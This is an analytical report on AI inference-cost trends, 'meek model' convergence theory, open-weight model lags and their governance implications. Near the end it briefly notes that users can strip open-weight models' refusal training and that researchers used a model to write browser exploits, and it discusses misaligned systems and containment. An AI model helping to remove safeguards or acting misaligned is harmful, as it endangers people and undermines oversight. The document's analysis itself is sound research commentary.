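The cost of reaching a given score falls over time, but Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rises by 3× to 18× a year. Both can happen because better scores take much more inference. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a new record takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In 2024, OpenAI's o3 at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on the reasoning test ARC-AGI.

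To see how much of the progress in scores went with higher spending, the team turned the regression around. They first fitted the score to time alone, then added price:

logit(score) = α + βt·t + βp·log(price)

Controlling for price cuts the time coefficient for the unbeaten models on GPQA-Diamond from 1.30 to 0.68. The ratio of right to wrong answers grew 3.7-fold a year overall, but only about twofold a year at constant cost. About half of the measured progress is therefore associated with higher spending. The coefficient falls much less on AIME, from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, from 1.1 to 0.89. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved performance in mathematics and coding without directly making inference more expensive.

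The "half" does not apply to the record-setting models that get most of the attention. GPQA-Diamond has only seven of these, and their time coefficient is 1.00 whether or not price is included. Because the later models also cost more, seven are too few to separate the effect of time from that of price. The range of 3× to 18× a year is also based on a few record-setting models per benchmark.

High costs make independent testing harder. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models costs thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a university group that wants to compare several models on several benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to publish what their runs cost. For regulators, this pattern in prices means a dangerous ability is likely to be expensive at first, so few people can use it heavily. But if its price falls by a factor of 5 to 12 a year, or 31 as in the top band,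 regulators may have only a year or two before it is cheap.

### The estimate as an input to forecasts

Forecasters have already put the 3.2× figure to use. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models what a software intelligence explosion would require. In this model, AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough and also become cheaper to run quickly enough, because without more chips only greater efficiency adds more automated researchers. The efficiency condition is that each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double efficiency:

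Efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort > 1

Tadepalli's central estimate is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four yearly growth rates in natural logarithms. Half the weight goes to the inference estimate (ln 3.22 = 1.17). The other half is split equally among Ho and colleagues' training estimate, a similar one for image recognition, and the part of the gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that does not depend on scale. Two of the four inputs come from papers that Lynch co-wrote.

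The conditions for an explosion hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency growth affects the outcome more than all the other inputs combined, so the details of the hardware adjustment matter. With the other inputs unchanged, efficiency returns drop below one if the inference estimate is under about 2.9× a year. An estimate of 3.5× gives returns of 1.12, and 2.3× gives 0.87. Tadepalli acknowledges that the estimate comes from a small set of open models over a short period. The model also leaves out the computing power that research experiments need. It can't settle whether an explosion is likely, but its sensitivity to efficiency growth is a good reason to measure that growth better.

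### EnigmaEval

Estimating efficiency requires a score that both old and new models can reach, but EnigmaEval began with tasks that no model could yet do. Researchers at Scale AI, the Center for AI Safety and MIT released it in February 2025, and Lynch is a co-author. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* describes it as a test of whether models can make unexpected connections and solve problems without explicit instructions.

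The puzzles come from puzzle hunts, in which teams solve a series of puzzles, often without instructions. According to Scale AI's *EnigmaEval* page, the original set had 1,184 puzzles from eight sources. The 949 "normal" ones include puzzles from Puzzled Pint, a monthly pub event for beginners. The 235 "hard" ones, many from the MIT Mystery Hunt, take five or more complex steps and give solvers little chance to check their progress. Models receive each puzzle either in its original layout or as a transcription by human annotators, which helps separate failures of reasoning from failures to read the page. A program compares the final answer with the official one, so a model gets no credit for a nearly complete solution.

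OpenAI's o1 scored highest in the early comparison, solving 7% of the normal puzzles and none of the hard ones, or 5.65% overall. By July 2025 the top overall score was 13%. On Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* leaderboard in October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 39.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 37.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 36.8%. The margins of error overlap, so the three models are effectively tied.

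An overall score of 39% doesn't show whether models can now solve the hard puzzles. These make up only a fifth of the original set, so a model could reach 39% by solving only about half of the normal ones. Models could also have memorized some answers. The researchers took the puzzles and solutions from online archives, which developers may have included in their training data. Scale also released a public version with 1,161 puzzles in July 2026. Epoch AI notes that Scale tested most models after the benchmark came out and marks those results with a warning about contamination.

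Newer puzzle benchmarks deal with some of these problems. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) dates its 23,777 puzzles, so its creators can test models separately on puzzles that appeared after most of them had finished training. On a shared set of 255 puzzles, GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%, while none of the nine models tested solved 17 of the puzzles. The scores aren't comparable with EnigmaEval's because the puzzles differ, but they confirm that models have become much better at this kind of task. An error analysis in *PuzzleWorld* (2025), another benchmark, found that earlier models struggled partly because they reasoned short-sightedly, relied too much on language and could not sketch, which many visual puzzles require.

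Neither EnigmaEval leaderboard lists the cost of a run or the number of tokens used. Several leading entries ran at "high" or "xhigh" reasoning settings, which usually means more tokens per puzzle. Without those numbers, nobody can repeat the GPQA-Diamond analysis to see how much of the rise from 6% to 39% came from better methods and how much from spending more on each puzzle.

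## Whether cheap models catch up with expensive ones

Falling prices let more people afford a model with a given score, but the best models keep improving too. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that cheap models will catch up anyway. They define a "meek" model as one trained or run on a small, fixed budget, such as $1,000. A frontier model's budget grows every year, but they expect the returns to compute to diminish so steeply that the extra money eventually buys little advantage.

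### The argument from diminishing returns

Hardware improvements let a dollar buy 1.4× as much computation each year (g_h), and algorithms improve 2.8× a year (g_alg), a figure from Ho and colleagues. Both kinds of developer benefit from these improvements, but only the frontier developer also increases its spending, which grows 3.57× a year (g_i). Gundlach and colleagues get the 3.57× by dividing the 5× yearly growth of deep-learning training runs by the 1.4× from hardware. The meek model's effective compute therefore grows 3.9× a year and the frontier model's grows 14×.

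Putting both into the scaling law gives the gap in loss after t years, where C0 is the compute that both start with:

Loss gap = A·[(g_h·g_alg)^t·C0]^(−α) − A·[(g_h·g_alg·g_i)^t·C0]^(−α)

The gap is zero at the start, when the meek budget is also the largest anyone spends. Both terms then shrink towards zero, the frontier's faster, so the gap rises and later falls. Setting its derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

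t = ln[ln(g_h·g_alg·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_alg)] / (α·ln g_i)

With the paper's main exponent, α = 0.155, the peak comes after 0.66 / 0.197, or about 3.3 years. With Kaplan's 2020 exponent of 0.057, it comes after about 9 years. For a budget like that of GPT-2, which cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, the peak falls in 2022 with the paper's exponent and in 2028 with Kaplan's. The height of the peak doesn't depend on α, and is about 24% of the removable loss that both models started with.

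A gap in loss is hard to interpret, so the paper also calculates how much text an ideal observer would need to tell with 95% confidence which model predicts it better. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap. For a $1,000 budget, the gap peaks at about 0.2, which takes about 13 tokens to detect, while a gap of 0.01 takes about 265. Two models that are hard to tell apart in a short exchange can therefore be easy to tell apart over a long one.

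Most people run models but never train them, and the paper predicts much faster convergence for them. It assumes that inference prices fall 9× a year, so a user with a fixed budget can run a model with 9× the effective parameters each year. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model that size takes about 81× the compute to train. The user can soon afford to run the frontier model and can then gain no further. Most of the price falls that Lynch's group later measured were slower than 9× a year, but the argument works even if prices fall only about 2.2× a year. It also depends on somebody paying to train the frontier model and then selling cheap access to it or to a smaller copy.

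The paper has only limited data of its own. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, quickly approached the best score at any price. This is probably due in part to top scores nearing the test's maximum. Gundlach and colleagues had no training budgets to compare, so they used parameter counts as a rough substitute. By that measure the gap looked constant or even growing, and they call the evidence inconclusive. The data therefore give more support to the claim about running models than to the claim about training them.

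### If small runs gain less from better algorithms

The formula gives both developers the same 2.8× a year from algorithms. Four months later, Gundlach, Lynch and others found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that small training runs gain far less. If that is right, the meek model improves more slowly than the formula predicts.

The table shows how much this matters. Its calculations are not from the paper. They keep α at 0.155 and frontier growth at 14× a year, and change only the meek model's algorithmic gain. The middle row uses Forethought's estimate for a fixed run of 10^18 FLOP. The last row is a deliberately extreme case where the meek model benefits only from cheaper hardware.

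| Meek model's yearly gain from algorithms | Gap peaks after | Peak gap, as share of initial removable loss | Gap after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | 3.3 years | 24% | 1% |
| 1.9× | 3.9 years | 35% | 5% |
| None | 5.8 years | 65% | 35% |

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel whose co-authors include Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, replies that scale-dependent progress has the same effect as a higher growth rate for the frontier's investment, and that the gap in loss still goes to zero. This is correct and consistent with the last row of the table. But a gap that is still a third of the initial removable loss after 20 years is little comfort to a small developer, and regulators can't plan around eventual convergence without knowing when the gap will become small.

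### One trend, two measures

The sequel also asks whether loss is the right thing to measure. Let P(C) be any measure of performance that never falls as compute C grows. Fogelson and colleagues call it meek if the gap between two developers vanishes whenever both have exponentially growing compute, whatever the two growth rates b > a > 1:

P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0) → 0 as t → ∞

They call a measure "mighty" if the gap does not vanish. Any measure with an upper bound is meek, because both developers approach the same ceiling. An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C. (The proof assumes that the measure's rate of growth relative to log log C eventually only rises or only falls.)

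The double logarithm marks the boundary because the logarithms of b^t and a^t are t·ln b and t·ln a, which move apart but keep a fixed ratio. A second logarithm turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so if performance grows exactly like log log C, the gap settles at a constant. Such growth is very slow, since going from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP raises ln ln C only from 3.8 to 4.5. Nearly any unbounded measure that people would care about grows faster, so in practice whether cheap models catch up depends on whether the measure has a ceiling.

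The same ability can often be measured on a scale with a ceiling, such as success rate, and on one without, such as task length. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and a model fails each with probability ε. The longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Cutting ε from 1% to 0.5% raises its success rate on a ten-step task only modestly, from 90% to 95%, but doubles the length of task it can finish half the time.

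Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. They assume that the frontier horizon doubles every seven months and that a meek model, level with the frontier at GPT-4's release in March 2023, follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their published constants give these values:

| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Meek horizon | Frontier success on a 4-hour task | Meek success on a 4-hour task |
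|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

The gap in success rate rises from 13 points to 46 and then falls to 8, while the gap in task length grows from under an hour to about 14,000 hours. The paper describes its curves as stylised, not as forecasts, and the frontier is already ahead of them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours according to Mozilla, compared with about three hours on the assumed trend.

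Which column matters depends on the user. An engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours will eventually find the cheap model good enough, while one who wants to hand over longer and longer projects will keep paying for the best. In chess, a budget phone can now defeat the world champion, which is enough for anyone who only wants to beat humans, but engines still differ greatly in strength when they play each other.

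### Competition, secrecy and training beyond human text

That last point leads to an objection, accepted in the sequel, that some rewards depend on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a tiny lead is enough to win it, and the frontier developer always has at least a tiny lead. The theorems don't cover this case, because the reward depends on several developers' performance at once. How much this limits the argument depends on the field. Rank matters a great deal in financial trading or in attacking a defended network, but much less in translating a letter.

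The theory also assumes that better methods spread to everyone. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They fitted each model's MMLU-Pro score, logit-transformed, to its training compute, its release period and its developer. A developer's effect converts into an equivalent amount of compute:

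Compute factor = 10^(developer effect / effect of a tenfold increase in compute)

For Microsoft this is 10^(1.407/0.789), or about 60, meaning its models scored as well as small developers' models that used 60 times as much compute. DeepSeek's factor was only 2.3. Models from the same developer also differed in efficiency, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Factors like these look bad for small developers, but a large factor doesn't necessarily come from a secret technique. Mertens and colleagues count high-quality data and teacher models as part of a developer's advantage, and their compute figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher models. The advantages also mattered most below the frontier. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance, although this depends on an outside estimate of how much compute OpenAI used for GPT-4.5.

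Shared progress came to 7.5× over the whole period, which seems to support the meek-models argument. However, in the regression, all of that gain came before the middle period (October 2023 to June 2024). This may be noise, since the study has only three periods and leaves out reasoning models, but it is still a reason not to assume that shared methods improve at a steady 2.8× a year. According to the sequel, secrecy delays convergence but does not prevent it, as long as some progress is shared. The last row of the first table shows how long the delay could be.

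Training beyond human text is a more serious problem. *Meek Models* says models converge because they all approach the same fixed target, the distribution of text that people write. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change that target, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure what happens then. Their caution looks justified, since OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while the models became far more capable. The sequel avoids part of this problem by allowing any measure of performance, but it still places both developers on the same curve, P(C). If a frontier company trains on problems and feedback that nobody else has, its curve may have a higher ceiling, and then the developers' performance need not converge even on a bounded measure.

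Spending on frontier models can't keep growing at the assumed rate either, because an increase of 3.57× a year would multiply it by more than 300,000 in a decade. Fogelson and colleagues note that the compute gap could shrink if revenue stops keeping up with spending, which would help the cheap models on every measure.

### How far open-weight models lag

Most measurements of catching up compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind closed models on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, up from three months in its previous study. The test was lenient, because it counted an open model as level unless the closed one was significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

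*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These lags depend on the date of measurement. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap had grown by a day each day since.

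Government testers tend to find longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests. Epoch AI notes that open models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. None of these studies cover models that companies have not released.

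The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks and on simulated corporate networks, one of which requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, measured a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The two studies' methods differ too much to tell whether the gap is narrowing.

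The gap in the length of tasks that open and closed models can handle can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach a given task length 4.4 months after closed ones, which means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74× as long. When closed models can handle 12-hour tasks, the difference is five hours, and at 120 hours it would be 51. Mozilla also finds that the task length open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in under a year, which probably indicates that the trends are based on too few models.

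None of this tests the meek-models theory directly, because open-weight developers don't have fixed budgets. By Epoch AI's estimates, Llama 2-70B took 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2023 and DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 in 2026, 12 times as much. A developer with a fixed budget would fall more months behind the frontier even as its models' scores converged with the frontier's. If it had kept to GPT-4's budget since March 2023 and progressed at 55% of the frontier's speed, it would now be about 20 months behind. The actual lag of three to eight months shows how quickly well-funded followers can copy the frontier, but it is little evidence of what anyone could train for $1,000.

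The paper predicts fast convergence for people who only run models, and a 2025 finding by Epoch AI supports this. Models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less, according to Epoch AI's overview page *Open-weight models*.

### What convergence would mean for governance

*Meek Models* describes a "governance window", a period when a few developers are far ahead and rules can target them. Trusted organisations can use this time to learn how dangerous models behave before everyone has one. The paper acknowledges that the same period also lets a small group accumulate power. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that heavy investment by a safety-minded developer could improve safety, because a larger lead leaves more time for research. That works only if competitors don't respond by spending more and the developer uses the time for safety.

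Compute thresholds would weaken as cheap models catch up with expensive ones. The paper cites thresholds of 10^26 FLOP in the United States and 10^25 in the European Union. Cheaper hardware doesn't affect a limit stated in FLOP, but better algorithms do. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.8× a year, a developer could do with 10^25 FLOP what had taken 10^26 about 2.2 years earlier. At the *Origin* paper's rate of 2.1× a year, the gap would be 3.1 years. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro is already just under the European threshold, though CAISI placed the model only eight months behind the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that governments would need much more capacity for monitoring, or new targets such as data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. Those targets are harder to observe than large clusters of chips, so regularly lowering a compute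 threshold may still be more practical.

Export controls on chips face the same problem. Fogelson and colleagues argue that for abilities with a ceiling, controls only delay a rival, provided the rival keeps benefiting from some progress in hardware and algorithms. That delay can still be useful if it is long enough to prepare defences. Where unbounded performance matters, controls can preserve a lasting advantage.

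Some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, do most of their harm once a model reaches a fixed level of capability. If better algorithms and hardware keep making these abilities cheaper, restricting the frontier developers only delays wider access to them. Other dangers have no obvious limit, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit or how fast an attack adapts to defenders. In those cases, the outcome also depends on whether defenders have the better models.

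AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The lag is short, and attacks are cheap. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to write working exploits based on Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Each exploit cost about $1,000.

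Convergence also changes what alignment has to achieve. When there are only a handful of frontier models, a few companies' training methods determine how the most capable systems behave. Fogelson and colleagues argue that once many models have similar ability, what matters for safety depends on the threat. If one misaligned system can cause a catastrophe, safety depends on the worst model that anyone can run, and every new developer adds risk. If well-behaved systems can jointly contain a bad one, the average model's behaviour matters more, and having many capable models may be protective. In either case, a low rate of misbehaviour isn't reassuring if the harm from each incident grows with capability, because the expected harm can rise even while the rate falls.
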